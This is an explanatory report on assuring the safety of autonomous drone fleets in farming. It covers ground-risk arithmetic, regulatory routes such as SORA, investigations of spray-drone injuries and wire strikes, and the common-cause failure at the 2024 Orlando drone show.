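# Safety assurance of autonomous drone fleets in farming and other open environments

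## What has to be assured when drones fly over open land

A drone is an aircraft with no one on board. The word also covers the ground station and the radio link, because a fault in either can bring the aircraft down. Official texts use UAS, UAV or RPAS to mean the same thing. Farmers use drones to spray pesticide, spread seed and photograph crops, and some now fly several at once as a fleet, a group of drones that one crew runs as a single operation. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that such an operation is unlikely enough to hurt people or damage their property.

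Farm drones are already common. China has more than 300,000, which cover 30.67 million hectares a year, according to state television figures cited in Global Times' *China's agricultural drone fleet exceeds 300,000 units, ranking first in the world* (2026). DJI Agriculture (2026), the farm division of the Chinese manufacturer DJI, has over 600,000 machines in more than 100 countries by its own count. In the United States, the area treated by drones grew from 3.7 million acres in 2023 to 16.4 million (6.6 million hectares) in 2025, according to the American Farm Bureau Federation's *Drones Taking Off in Ag*. Martin (2026) reports in *Agricultural Drones Take Off as Treated Acreage Quadruples in Just Two Years* that about 5,500 registered spray drones did that work for 2,588 certified operations, or roughly two drones each.

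The area figures may not be comparable. Martin also gives a 2021 total for China of 175.5 million acres (about 71 million hectares), more than twice the 2026 area, though there were fewer than half as many drones. One total probably counts every pass over a field and the other counts each field once.

### A fleet at work

*Architecture for Multi-Unmanned Aerial Vehicles based Autonomous Precision Agriculture Systems* (Temesgen, Minyelshowa and Negash, 2026) describes a typical arrangement for crop scouting. A farm manager marks out the land at a ground station, a computer with a radio link to every drone. Software draws a route of back-and-forth sweeps that covers the whole plot with as few turns as possible, since turning drains the battery. It then cuts the route into pieces and sends one to each drone, which follows its list of points by satellite positioning.

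The length of the piece each drone gets depends on its battery. The rule is d = (b − 10) / c, where d is the distance the drone may fly, b is its charge in per cent, 10 is a reserve, and c is the charge it used per unit of distance on its last flight. A drone that used 40 per cent of its charge over 4 km has a c of 10 per km, so with 80 per cent in the battery it gets 7 km. This distance may be wrong if the wind or load has changed since the last flight, as the same authors note that both affect how much energy a drone uses.

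During flight, each drone keeps comparing its charge with the distance left. If it cannot finish, it notifies the ground station, passes the remaining points to the nearest drone that can take them (or stores them for its own next flight) and goes to a battery swapping station. Losing one drone therefore has little effect on the others, but Temesgen and colleagues call the ground controller an obvious point of failure.

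A spraying fleet works much the same way, with a tank to refill as well as a battery to change. A remote pilot, the person legally responsible for the flight, oversees the fleet and may do so without steering. Sometimes a visual observer helps by watching the drones and the sky. A photograph in Global Times shows one worker running two large spray drones over a cornfield in Jiangsu. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has allowed one pilot to control up to three, according to AgTechNavigator's *DJI drone report* (2025).

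### What "autonomous" covers

Manufacturers and researchers use the word "autonomous" for quite different things. Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies*, class drones as manual, semi-automatic or automatic, and call a drone automatic if it can carry out a pre-planned flight without human intervention. A sprayer that flies up and down a programmed path counts as automatic under this definition, although people still plan the route, check the sensors before take-off and inspect the machine afterwards.

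The scouting fleet above is more autonomous, because software on each drone changes the plan during the flight. A drone can abandon a row, hand it to a neighbouring drone and leave for a fresh battery. A drone that chooses its own targets is more autonomous still, such as one that identifies weeds in camera images and sprays only those.

The evidence an assessor needs changes along this scale. For a programmed path, the assessor can check the route on a map before takeoff. Once drones replan, there is no single route to check, so the assessor has to examine the replanning rules under every plausible combination of charge, wind and radio contact. If drones also choose targets, the assessor needs to know how often the software mistakes one thing for another in that particular crop and light. A single flight can combine all of these, so an assessor can learn very little from the label "autonomous".

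### Why a field is harder than a factory

A factory can fence off a robot and wire the gate so that the robot stops when someone opens it. A farm has no equivalent. Walkers, children, livestock and neighbours' tractors can come near the drone, and power lines and sudden gusts are further hazards. The nearest substitute is a geofence, a programmed boundary that makes the drone stop, return or land when it reaches the edge, but a geofence doesn't keep people out.

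Drones are also most useful on difficult ground. Martin lists wet soil, terraces, rough terrain and irregular fields among the places where they work better than larger equipment, and the agricultural economist Zhou Li told Global Times that they have clear advantages in hilly districts and scattered plots. Yet Temesgen and colleagues rely on off-the-shelf radio equipment because, they argue, most farmland is flat and free of obstacles. That may hold for a large cereal farm, but on a terraced tea plantation a hillside can cut the radio link.

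The main hazards are these:

| Hazard | How it arises | Who or what is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of power or control | A battery, motor or flight computer fails; the radio link or satellite signal drops out | Anyone beneath the drone or in its path |
| Collision | The drone meets a crop-dusting plane, a wire, a vehicle or another drone in its own fleet | People aboard the plane or vehicle; people under the wreckage |
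| Misidentification | Software overlooks a person or animal, or takes a crop plant for a weed | People and animals in the field; the crop |
| Spray drift | Air carries pesticide beyond the area meant for treatment | Neighbours, their crops, insects and water |
| Ground-crew error | Someone loads the wrong route, fits a worn battery, skips maintenance or walks up to turning rotors | The crew first, then anyone in the rows above |

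Batteries are one of the top three causes of failure in small drones, according to *Prognostics-Informed Battery Reconfiguration in a Multi-Battery Small UAS Energy System* (Sharma and Atkins, 2021). The paper explains that a weak battery is worse in a drone than in a car because the electronics that drive the motors shut down when the voltage of a lithium-polymer cell falls below about 3.3 volts, and a multi-rotor drone without thrust falls. Growers who already fly drones list limited battery life among their main complaints, along with weather and durability, in NAAA's *Farmers Perceptions of Agricultural Drones Presented at the Ag Aviation Expo* (2025).

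AVweb's *Ag Aircraft Drone Encounters Increased In 2025 Season* reports figures on near misses from the National Agricultural Aviation Association (NAAA), the US trade body for crop dusting. In 2025, 20 per cent of aerial application operators reported at least one unsafe encounter with a drone, up from 16 per cent in 2024 and 11 per cent in 2023. These figures are for encounters rather than collisions, and crop-dusting pilots compete with drones for work, which may affect what they report. Still, a rise was to be expected because the acreage that drones treat had more than quadrupled.

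The categories in the table also overlap. *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025) describes how small faults can grow into failures in flight, such as a broken blade. An investigator might file that accident under loss of control when the cause was an inspection skipped weeks earlier.

### Reliability and safety

Reliability means that the drone keeps working, while safety means that nobody comes to harm, even when it stops working. Engineers have a design philosophy for each. *Advances in UAV Avionics Systems Architecture, Classification and Integration* (2025) describes "safe-life" design, in which engineers try to make every part last its whole service life without failing, and "fail-safe" design, in which they assume that parts will fail and provide a harmless way for that to happen. According to the same review, aviation engineers aim for rates of one catastrophic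 failure (which kills several people) per billion flight hours and one hazardous failure (which causes injuries or some loss of life) per 10 million.

No cheap flight computer is that reliable, so the designer has to add other safeguards. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026), written for search-and-rescue fleets, assumes that a single flight computer fails about once in 10,000 hours. It adds a separate runtime monitor, which checks during flight that the conditions for safe operation still hold and triggers a prepared response if they do not, in this case a return to base. To get from one failure in 10,000 hours to one hazardous failure in 10 million hours, the monitor would have to catch 999 of every 1,000 computer failures before they endanger anyone.

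People can do the same job as the monitor. *Probability of a UAS Flyaway* (Franken, Metz and Zuidhof, 2025), a white paper from the Dutch association of professional drone operators, reports that the association's members lost control of drones many times between 2011 and 2023 but never had a flyaway, meaning a drone that leaves its planned airspace and ends its flight outside it. The paper attributes this to the pilots' training.

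Reliability and safety can also conflict. A flight termination system deliberately ends a runaway drone's flight before it can reach a village. Franken and colleagues object that the device is more likely to malfunction than the drone is to escape, and that without a parachute it causes a direct crash. The objection is reasonable in principle, but they give no failure data for termination systems, and their members would have to buy the systems.

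Spray drift from a drone can ruin the vines in a neighbouring field even when the drone flies its route perfectly and empties its tank on schedule.

### The basic arithmetic

For a drone that falls out of the sky, the standard estimate is a product of three numbers:

**harm per flight hour = failure rate × chance of hitting a person × chance of serious injury**

*Multi-Aircraft Scheduling Optimization in Urban Environments* (2024) sets it out this way and calculates the middle term by multiplying the area of the crash zone by the population density. *Evolutionary Biparty Multiobjective UAV Path Planning* (2026) uses the same calculation for pedestrians, and for vehicles it replaces population density with traffic density.

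If a drone fails once per 1,000 flight hours and has an impact area of 10 m² (0.00001 km²), the expected number of people in that area is 0.00005 over farmland with 5 people per km². Multiplying this by the failure rate gives 5 expected strikes per 100 million flight hours. Over a town with 5,000 people per km², the rate is 5 per 100,000 flight hours. Both densities are band limits in the official ground-risk table that CAA Norway's *Select intrinsic Ground Risk Class* reproduces.

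The last factor, the chance of serious injury, depends on the energy of the impact and on shelter from trees and roofs. Setting this chance at one is prudent for heavy sprayers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) use 290 joules as the upper limit for a non-lethal impact, and a 50 kg drone exceeds that after falling 60 centimetres.

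JARUS, a group of experts from national aviation authorities, sets the benchmark for acceptable risk at less than one death on the ground per million flight hours in its *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). If every strike kills, the death rate for the drone over farmland is one-twentieth of that limit, while the rate for the same drone over the town is 50 times the limit.

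The 10 m² impact area used above suits a fairly small drone and needs correcting for a real sprayer. EASA assigns 6.5 m² to drones up to 1 m across and 65 m² to those up to 3 m. With 65 m², the farmland figure rises to about 33 per 100 million hours, which is still within the benchmark, but only by a factor of three. EASA's areas are deliberately cautious because they assume the aircraft glides in and slides along the ground, and EASA lets operators of multi-rotor drones that fall steeply calculate their own.

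The failure rate is the least certain number. It comes from an older survey. *UAS Operators Safety and Reliability Survey* (Osborne, Lantair and colleagues, 2020) covered 1,500 UK companies, of which 10 per cent replied. Of those that replied, 49 per cent expected a critical failure within every 500 hours. The result agreed with earlier studies, but it records what companies believed, and flight logs might show something different. Later writers have tended to omit the response rate, as Sharma and Atkins do when they cite a survey of 1,500 companies.

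Newer figures look far better. Franken and colleagues collected statements from DJI that average 1.75 departures from the planned airspace per 100,000 flight hours. Another 41 operators reported one flyaway in 1.41 million hours, which is 0.7 per million hours, not the 1.4 printed in the white paper. With only one event, the true rate could easily be several times higher. The operators' association also counted most of its data in flights and converted them to hours by assuming 20 minutes per flight.

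Neither figure can simply replace the old failure rate. Both exclude a drone that drops straight down onto a field worker, because it has not left its planned airspace. The DJI models on the list are inspection, survey and cargo drones, not crop sprayers, and the operators all work to audited manuals. The authors concede that manufacturers and operators have an interest in low numbers, but reply that no national authority has published anything better. The FAA's *Are there statistics available about mechanical failure of small UAS or drones* partly supports them, since it gives no general rate and leaves operators to work out their own. The difference matters because a failure rate 100 times lower would bring even the flight over the town, with its 10 m² impact area, inside the benchmark.

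People are never spread evenly over the land, but all of these calculations assume that they are. The population maps for European operators currently give a single density for each area, as EASA notes, so a field and the footpath beside it get the same number. If two walkers stop to watch in a 1,000 m² corner of the field, the density there is 2,000 people per km², and a drone that fails above that corner is 400 times more likely to hit someone than it would be at the average farmland density.

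The number of drones also matters, because three drones in the air accumulate three flight hours every hour. If each of China's 300,000 drones flew 200 hours a year, an illustrative figure, a rate of 5 strikes per 100 million hours would mean three people struck every year. The formula also treats failures as happening one at a time, but a single fault in the ground station could disable the whole fleet at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and JARUS recommends a specific check for it when several drones fly relative to one another.

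The JARUS benchmark counts only deaths among people who have no part in the operation. It excludes the crew, who are presumed to have accepted the risk knowingly. This is a large exclusion on a farm, where the people nearest the rotors are usually the crew members who change the batteries. The benchmark also excludes toxic exposure over time and environmental damage, and so omits most of the effects of spray drift.

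### Safety cases and routes to permission

Because no single number can cover all this, assessors ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. For a spraying fleet, the top claim might be that three drones can treat a particular field in winds below a set limit without endangering anyone outside it. That claim depends on narrower ones: that the field is empty, that a drone with a failing battery will land in time, and that the geofence works. Each needs its own evidence, such as a site survey, discharge tests or flight logs. The argument holds only in the stated conditions, so a case based on an empty field in April is no longer valid once fruit pickers are working there.

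JARUS's *SORA Annex E* (2024) separates integrity, meaning how much safety a measure adds, from assurance, meaning how the applicant proves it. Applicants often confuse the two. A geofence that would stop every escape has high integrity, but its assurance is low if the only proof is a claim in a sales leaflet. The "Comprehensive Safety Portfolio", the set of documents an applicant submits at the end, is the closest thing to a safety case in the JARUS method. If the evidence is insufficient, the applicant may have to change the operation or the drone, add safeguards or do more analysis.

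How much of the safety argument an operator has to make depends on how it gets permission to fly. Under a general rule, the regulator has already made the argument for everyone, and the operator only has to comply. *Risk Assessment for Autonomous Landing in Urban Environments using Semantic Segmentation* (2024) cites a European rule for one class of drone, under which the drone's horizontal distance from uninvolved people must be at least equal to its flying height, and never less than 30 metres. Such a rule is easy to follow and does not account for how good the drone is.

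In a case-by-case exemption, the applicant argues that it should be excused from a rule its operation would break. Farm Policy News' *FAA Exemption Expands Drone Use in Ag* (2024) reports that the Texan manufacturer Hylio got such an exemption to fly drones of 55 pounds (25 kg) or more together. Handling each case separately suits a new technology with few applicants, but it becomes harder as applications increase. Davis (2025), in *Drones*, counts 40 US waivers for farm drones in 2021 and 1,500 by January 2025.

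The remaining route is a scored risk assessment, of which Europe's SORA is the best-known example. The operator rates the danger to people on the ground and in the air on fixed scales, and the score determines how much evidence the authority will want.

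## Spray-drone accidents on farms: rotors, power lines and lost control

The three serious injuries and one death described below all happened to members of the drone's own crew, whom the JARUS benchmark excludes. Accidents that damage only the drone or property are far more common, and in Japan's official counts most of them involve wires.

### A take-off at Depew, Iowa

On 12 August 2025 a 21-year-old pilot was preparing an XAG P100 Pro, a four-rotor spray drone with a maximum weight of 194 pounds (88 kg). According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, he finished his checks, backed away and started the take-off, then walked back towards the drone to collect some used batteries. As he bent down, he sensed that the drone was too close and raised his hands to shield his face, and a rotor blade seriously injured one hand.

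The NTSB gives the probable cause as the pilot's failure to keep clear of the drone during take-off, but doesn't explain how the two came too close. The nearest weather station, 15 nautical miles away, recorded gusts of 15 knots, so the drone may have drifted towards him, or he may have walked up to it. The report gives no distances and doesn't mention sensors, interlocks or a minimum distance for the crew. The investigators did not visit the site, and they published their report five weeks after the accident.

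It is therefore unknown whether the drone could have sensed him. The manual for another XAG spray drone describes an obstacle radar that covers 40 degrees to either side, or 80 degrees in total. If the P100 Pro has something similar, a person approaching from the side or from behind would be outside its view. The P100 Pro's own manual, XAG's *P100 Pro 2023*, leaves it to the pilot to check that the space around the take-off point is open and far from crowds.

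An interlock is a device that blocks an action until some condition holds. One that kept the rotors from starting while anyone stood nearby might not have helped at Depew, because the pilot had already backed away when he gave the command. The drone would have had to keep checking for people until it had climbed out of reach. It would also have needed a safe way to respond if it detected someone. Cutting the motors would not have been safe, because the 88 kg machine could have fallen on the pilot's back. A control that the pilot had to hold down with both hands during take-off, like those on some factory presses, would at least have stopped him picking up batteries.

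A marked exclusion zone would probably not have stopped him either if the batteries were inside it, because he went back for them. The simplest remedy is to move the batteries out of the zone before starting the rotors.

### A landing at Minamisoma, Japan

An early public record of the Minamisoma accident, Aviation Safety Network's *Accident EAMS Robotics Aerospray AS10 JU323659D902, Friday 21 June 2024* (2024), reports that the drone "became uncontrollable" just after landing and injured both of an assistant's hands. The Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB) later read the flight log. Its official accident report, *航空事故調査報告書* (2025), explains that the drone had carried out a command the pilot did not know he had given.

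The drone was a six-rotor sprayer weighing up to 28.5 kg. In its automatic spraying mode it follows a line between two points that the pilot has recorded, and a sideways push on the right-hand stick makes it shift 4 m to the next row. Pilots are supposed to switch to manual mode before landing. This pilot forgot, and the log shows what followed:

1. At 05:38:05 the drone touched down for a battery change.
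2. About a second later the pilot let the stick return to the centre. The drone registers a landing only after its motors have stayed near minimum power for a full second, which they had not, so they sped up again.
3. At 05:38:08 he pushed the stick down to stop them and moved it slightly to the left, by 8.6 per cent of its range. Anything above about 5 per cent counted as a request for the next row.
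4. The drone tried to move left with one skid on the ground. It tipped to about 55 degrees and broke a propeller.
5. At 05:38:12 the pilot pushed the stick fully up, probably by reflex, and the drone accelerated to about 5.6 m/s.
6. One or two seconds later it hit the assistant, who was about 9 m from the landing spot with a tablet in his hand, watching the battery level.

The manual required a distance of 20 m, but nobody had told the assistant, who had not taken the manufacturer's course. The pilot said he had about four hours of flying experience, although his approval required ten. Before the previous day, he had not flown for ten months. He knew about the emergency stop but did not use it because the drone had already landed. The stop works only after the pilot holds the switch for three seconds, and only five or six seconds passed between the sideways command and the injury.

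Unlike the NTSB at Depew, the JTSB also examined the design. It noted that one stick controlled both height and sideways movement, and that the row-change function worked even on the ground. It asked manufacturers for designs that make such errors impossible, as well as collision avoidance and safer rotating parts. The manufacturer has since raised the threshold for a row change from about 5 to about 90 per cent of the stick's range. It has also disabled forward and backward movement in the automatic mode once the pilot has recorded the two points, so that pilots can't mistake it for manual. A row change can still happen on the ground, but a pilot is now much less likely to trigger one by accident.

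According to the log, the pilot had also released the stick too early in three of his four previous manual landings at the same paddy. Those releases caused no harm because the drone was in manual mode. Anyone who had reviewed the landings could have corrected the habit before somebody was hurt.

### How much distance is enough

An older accident shows that following a distance rule does not always prevent a death. *UAV, near Imsil-gun South Korea, 2009* summarises the official investigation into a Yamaha spray helicopter with a maximum weight of 94 kg. The crew had moved about 15 m away before take-off. A trim switch, which sets a control's neutral point, was in the wrong position, and the helicopter flew 18 m backwards in six seconds and killed the pilot.

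The investigators judged that 15 m was too short a distance. They also recommended that Yamaha consider software that stops the engine from starting when the trim switches are set wrongly. Such an interlock only has to check the machine's own settings, so it needs no sensor to detect people. It would very likely have prevented this death, but it would not have helped at Depew.

At Kokonoe in July 2023, a pilot was practising alone with water in the tank when his drone drifted towards a road-sign post. He tried to stop it from 3 m away but passed through the wrong mode for about a second. The drone hit the post, bounced back and struck him. According to JTSB's *航空事故調査報告書* (2024), the collision did not stop the motors because they cut out only after the drone stays tilted by 15 degrees or more.

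| Accident | Maximum weight | Distance the crew was meant to keep | Where the injured person was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imsil, 2009 | 94 kg | 15 m | About 15 m away at the start |
| Kokonoe, 2023 | 35.7 kg | 5 m clear before flight (manual); 20 m (industry guideline) | About 3 m from the post |
| Minamisoma, 2024 | 28.5 kg | 20 m (manual) | About 9 m from the landing spot |
| Depew, 2025 | 88 kg | None given by the NTSB | Close beside the drone |

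The required distances do not rise with weight, and the lightest drone in the table has a longer required distance than the heaviest. Distance mainly gives the pilot time to react. At Minamisoma, the drone would have needed about two more seconds at its top speed to cover the missing 11 m, and that might have been enough time for the pilot to use the emergency stop.

Propeller guards would help when someone gets too close to a drone, and JTSB recommended them after the Kokonoe accident. *A Study on Accident Prevention through Analysis of Industrial Drone Accidents* (Byun and Rhim, 2019) calls them unrealistic because of their weight, and compares a drone to a ceiling fan, which has no cage because nobody is up there to touch it. The comparison works for a drone in mid-flight, but all four of these people were hit by drones at or close to ground level. Whether guards make sense on a sprayer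 depends on how much payload a farmer would give up for protection that matters mostly during take-off and landing.

### Crashes in Australia

Six Australian records from late 2024 and 2025 involve no injuries. In Aviation Safety Network's *Accident DJI, Thursday 16 January 2025* (2025) and *Accident DJI, Tuesday 18 November 2025* (2025), DJI spray drones in Queensland and New South Wales hit power lines and fell. A third hit a tree in Tasmania, according to *Accident DJI, Tuesday 10 December 2024* (2024).

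The other three drones stopped responding to their pilots. One near Mudgee also lost power, according to *Accident XAG, Monday 18 November 2024* (2024). The remaining two came down within about 16 km of Devonport aerodrome in Tasmania, the second in September, according to *Accident XAG, Tuesday 20 May 2025* (2025) and the law firm Carter Capner (2025).

All three drones that stopped responding were made by XAG, and all three that hit something were made by DJI. It is tempting to read a fault into that. But with three drones of each make, chance alone would produce such a clean split one time in ten, and the list is probably incomplete. Nor do the entries explain why the drones stopped responding. A lost radio link, a frozen flight computer and a flat battery would all look the same to a pilot whose stick has no effect. (The section on the SESAME trials deals with the modelling of battery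 failure.)

The groups can also overlap. In August 2026 a spray drone near Goulburn stopped responding and then struck a power line, according to Carter Capner's *RPAS Strikes Powerline During Agricultural Spraying* (2026). If accidents are classified by what the drone hit, this one counts as a wire strike, although a better map of the wires would not have prevented it.

### Why drones hit wires

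Wires are hard for cameras to detect because they are thin. If a camera has 1,280 pixels across a 90-degree view, each pixel covers about 25 mm at a distance of 20 m, so a 12 mm distribution line fills about half a pixel. It disappears against trees or a dark hillside. People also miss wires. *農薬散布における無人航空機の事故の状況*, a safety notice from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), describes an operator whose drone hit a wire that had blended into the background.

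Radar works better, but a smooth wire reflects a radar beam like a mirror, so most of the signal returns only when the drone faces the wire squarely. The retailer Quadrocopter says a newer DJI model, which is not a sprayer, can sense a 21.6 mm main line at speeds up to 25 m/s when facing it directly. The limit is 17 m/s where there are also 12 mm distribution lines. Rain, fog and the wire's position can reduce performance.

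Sprayers fly much more slowly than that, so direction is likely to be a bigger problem than speed. Many move sideways at the end of a row without turning. The Kokonoe drone kept its nose pointing south while it travelled east towards the post. A radar that covered 40 degrees on either side of the nose would have missed the post.

Many obstacle sensors cannot detect wires. In May 2026, a drone pilot surveying high-voltage lines in London relied on automatic obstacle avoidance and flew the drone into one. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2026) noted that the manufacturer had not designed the system to detect power lines.

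Operators therefore rely on checking the site before they fly. Guidance from Japan's farm ministry (MAFF), *平成31年度の無人航空機による農薬等の空中散布における安全対策について* (2019), tells the pilot and assistant to walk the site together and look especially for the lines that run from poles to houses and the stay wires that hold poles up. They can then mark no-fly areas on the spraying plan. Handa City's leaflet *電線の位置は確認しましたか？* advises spraying crews to fly parallel to obstacles rather than towards them and to stay in contact throughout.

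A buffer also has to cover the drone's stopping distance. In JTSB's tests after Kokonoe, the drone stopped in about 1 m when the pilot switched modes correctly, and in up to 2.9 m when he repeated the mistake. If it was moving at about 2.4 m/s, as in the accident, then stopping from its spraying speed of 4.2 m/s would take about 3 m, even with the correct switch. One second of reaction time adds 4.2 m and half the drone's width adds 1.1 m, for a total of more than 8 m before any allowance for wind or positioning error.

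Pilots often hit wires they already know about. In crewed spraying in Australia, 73 per cent of pilots who had a wire-strike accident knew the wire was there, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The median experience of pilots in wire-strike accidents and serious incidents was 4,800 hours. Japanese figures for uncrewed spraying suggest a similar problem. In fiscal 2021, 31 spraying drones and unmanned helicopters hit wires, but MAFF's annual summary, *令和３年度 無人航空機による空中散布に係る事故の概要*, attributes only seven accidents of any kind mainly to obstacles missed in the site check. At least 24 of the wire strikes must therefore have had another main recorded cause, such as misjudged distance or poor communication. The ministry classed 22 accidents as "other", so some of those crews may not have seen the wire either.

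Even when a wire is marked on the map, a pilot who is watching something else can forget it and hit it. A route planned to keep clear of the wire prevents this without relying on the pilot's memory, provided the map is right and the drone stays on the route.

### What the counts can support

Japan has published figures for years, but the series is easy to misread:

| Fiscal year | Accidents | Wire contacts | What the farm ministry counted |
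|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 68 | At least 26 | All reported spraying accidents |
| 2019 | 48 | 34 | All reported spraying accidents |
| 2020 | 23 | 10 | All reported spraying accidents |
| 2021 | 48 | 31 | All reported spraying accidents |
| 2022 | 3 | Not given | Pesticide accidents only |
| 2023 | 4 | Not given | Pesticide accidents only |
| 2024 | 7 | 3 | Pesticide accidents only |

The count fell from 48 to 3 because the definition changed. The later figures, from MAFF's *令和６年度無人航空機による空中散布に係る農薬事故の概要*, cover only cases such as drift, leaks and spraying the wrong field, so a drone that breaks a power line without spilling anything is no longer counted.

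Reporting duties have a similar effect. *Formulation of Incident Report Format for Flight of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Iida, Ebine and colleagues, 2023) gives 71 drone accidents across all uses reported to the transport ministry in fiscal 2020 and 139 in 2021. Spraying made up about a third in both years, based on the farm ministry's totals. Reporting became compulsory in December 2022, according to *事故注意喚起*, a leaflet from the Japanese agricultural aviation association (農林水産航空協会). In fiscal 2023 spraying's share was about 80 per cent by the transport ministry's count. Farmers had probably been reporting less than other operators, though they may instead have started flying much more. The shares are rough because the two ministries collected their figures separately.

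South Korea has less accident data. Asia Business Daily's *Era of 70,000 Drones... Drone Insurance Market Awakens* reports that the country had more than 70,000 registered drones of all kinds at the end of 2025, and quotes an insurance researcher on the need to start collecting operating data and accident statistics systematically. Byun and Rhim assembled 73 accidents from compensation claims, interviews with pilots and consumer complaints. In 40 of them, someone touched a propeller or collided with a drone. The injury site was recorded in 40 cases, and 27 of those were injuries to hands or arms. The sample covers hobby flying as well as work, so it can't give a rate for farms, but it includes minor injuries that official investigators never see. Byun and Rhim note that people tend not to report damage to their own drone, minor injuries or near misses.

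Legal definitions exclude other cases. Under the EU definition reproduced in *Accident and Serious Incident Reports*, a drone accident must occur between the time the machine is ready to move for a flight and the time it comes to rest with its main motors off. This would include the Minamisoma case but not a propeller that starts unexpectedly during a repair, which Byun and Rhim describe as a typical way to get hurt.

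Without flight hours, even a complete count of accidents would not show how risky spraying is. Crewed spraying in Australia had 154.8 accidents per million flight hours from 2005 to 2013, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *High Wires*. The published totals for drones are not enough to calculate the same rate. The closest figures are in Yamaha Motor's training slides, *2025年度 安全研修会* (2025), which chart the accident rate for Japan's unmanned spray helicopters. It falls from 10.4 to 5.7 per cent over 14 annual figures, against a target of under 3 per cent. The rate is presumably accidents per helicopter per year, which would not account for how much each helicopter flies.

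The American Farm Bureau Federation puts the area treated by drone in the United States in 2025 at 16.4 million acres. If a drone covers 20 to 60 acres an hour, that took between 270,000 and 820,000 flight hours. If Depew was the only serious injury that year, the 95 per cent range for the true rate is 0.03 to 20 serious injuries per million flight hours, which is wide because a single event is weak evidence. Any unreported injuries would raise these figures.

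### Crews beside the drone

The harm-per-hour formula in the previous section starts with a failure rate and assumes that people are spread evenly over the land. The Depew accident fits neither part of the formula. The NTSB recorded no drone failure before the injury, so a calculation that starts from failures would have given this accident a probability of zero.

The density is also wrong, because two crew members within 20 m of a drone amount to about 1,600 people per km², 320 times the farmland figure of 5. The crew are also nearby at the most dangerous moments, because the drone comes to them whenever it needs a battery or a refill.

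A fleet makes this more frequent. If three drones each return every ten minutes, the crew handles 18 landings and 18 take-offs an hour, an average of one every 100 seconds. Someone changing a battery on one drone may have their back to another that is landing. The pilot at Depew had only one drone to track, and he had started it himself.

An operator could put the landing spots more than 20 m apart and have the software hold each returning drone in the air until a crew member confirms that its spot is clear. The battery reserve would have to allow for the charge used while hovering before each landing.

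## The 2024 Orlando drone show: one error across 500 drones

Dozens of drones in a fleet of 500 collided or fell soon after take-off at a holiday light show in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024, and one seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. The farm accidents above each involved a single drone, whereas the Orlando failures began with settings that the whole fleet shared.

### The flight at Lake Eola

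The operator, Sky Elements, is a Texas company that puts on drone shows across the United States. It was flying Uvify IFOs, four-rotor drones about 27 cm across that weigh 2.18 pounds (1 kg). The sequence of events below comes from the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, which relies largely on information from the pilot and the company because no investigator travelled to the scene.

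The crew laid out the drones in a grid on a small peninsula in the lake. About five did not accept their launch data, so the crew worked on the Wi-Fi access points, and all 500 were on the network about five minutes before showtime. The crew then restarted the entire fleet to put it into "show ready" mode. After the restart, the status display showed green for all but two drones, which the crew took out of the show. The pilot armed the other 498 and started the countdown.

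Show drones normally rise in flat layers, one above another, but these layers rose unevenly. As the drones lit up and moved towards their first picture, they shifted position and height and collided. Video shows many of them falling and one streaking towards the audience. ABC News' *FAA probes holiday drone show accident that injured a boy in Florida* reports that the audience numbered in the thousands. A drone hit a boy in the face and chest. His parents told FOX 35 Orlando that he lost consciousness and later had open-heart surgery (*Missing flight path file led to loss of control*).

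Sky Elements recovered about 42 of the affected drones, the police found one, and about five probably sank in the lake. That makes about 48, or roughly one in ten of those that took off. Wind was not a factor, since the nearest station recorded only 6 knots. The pilot let the show continue, and the remaining drones finished it and landed normally.

The FAA suspended the waiver that had allowed Sky Elements to fly at night and near crowds, pending its own investigation and the NTSB's. It gave no date for lifting the suspension.

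### How the explanation changed

According to the preliminary report, the take-off was uneven because nobody had sent the launch parameter file, which contained the final flight paths, and because the centre of the show was misaligned. The final report, as summarised in WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), names the centre point as the main cause. The pilot had entered it about 5 m from the intended place, so the software gave drones the wrong flight paths, and several of them crossed during take-off. The summary does not mention the missing file. It may have been a side effect of the same mistake, or the investigators may have dropped it as a cause.

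The 5 m error could have caused collisions by giving drones the wrong flight paths. Moving every drone 5 m in the same direction would leave the gaps between them unchanged, but show software can pair each drone with the flight path that starts nearest to it. If Sky Elements' software did this, then with drones 1 m apart, most would get the path meant for a drone five places away. Those at the edge would get whatever paths were left over, and these could lead straight through the other drones.

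Two further errors affected where the drones flew. The heading was wrong by about 7°, which moved the show about 18 m closer to the spectators. (A 7° turn moves a drone that far if it is about 150 m from the pivot.) The geofence buffer, which is how far a drone may stray outside the planned flight area before the fence acts, was also wrong. Sky Elements had reduced it from 5 m to 1 m twelve days earlier, but the pilot's laptop still had the old value. Together, the 18 m shift and the extra 4 m of buffer put the fence up to 22 m closer to people than the company intended.

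The fence moved because its position depended on the show's heading. A drone could therefore be 15 m too close to the crowd and still be inside its fence. If the crew had fixed the fence to surveyed points on the shore, the fence might have stopped drones that came too close.

The investigators also found that when the crew adjusted the show's centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. This made no difference if the other two were the ones the crew removed, but if they flew, their positions did not match the rest of the fleet.

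### Why fleet risk is not single-drone risk multiplied

If each of 500 drones independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing during a show, the chance that all 500 work is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61 per cent, so the chance that at least one fails is about 39 per cent. The operator should expect to lose a drone every second show on average, and should keep people well clear. The chance of ten or more failures in one show is about 1 in 6 billion. For 48 failures, the probability has 76 zeros between the decimal point and the first non-zero digit.

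Dozens of drones failed in Orlando because their failures were not independent. If pilots enter a wrong centre point in, say, one of every 1,000 shows, a mass failure can happen about that often. Improving the motors or batteries will not change that rate.

Reliability engineers account for common-cause failures with a beta factor, the share of each unit's failures that affect all units at once. With a beta factor of 1 per cent, the fleet above would lose every drone in one show in 100,000.

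Average losses don't reflect this difference. A fleet that drops one drone every other show and a fleet that drops all 500 once in 1,000 shows both lose an average of half a drone per show. The harm-per-hour formula gives them the same score if the same number of people are underneath. A pilot can take over one stray drone and steer it away from people, though not 500 at once.

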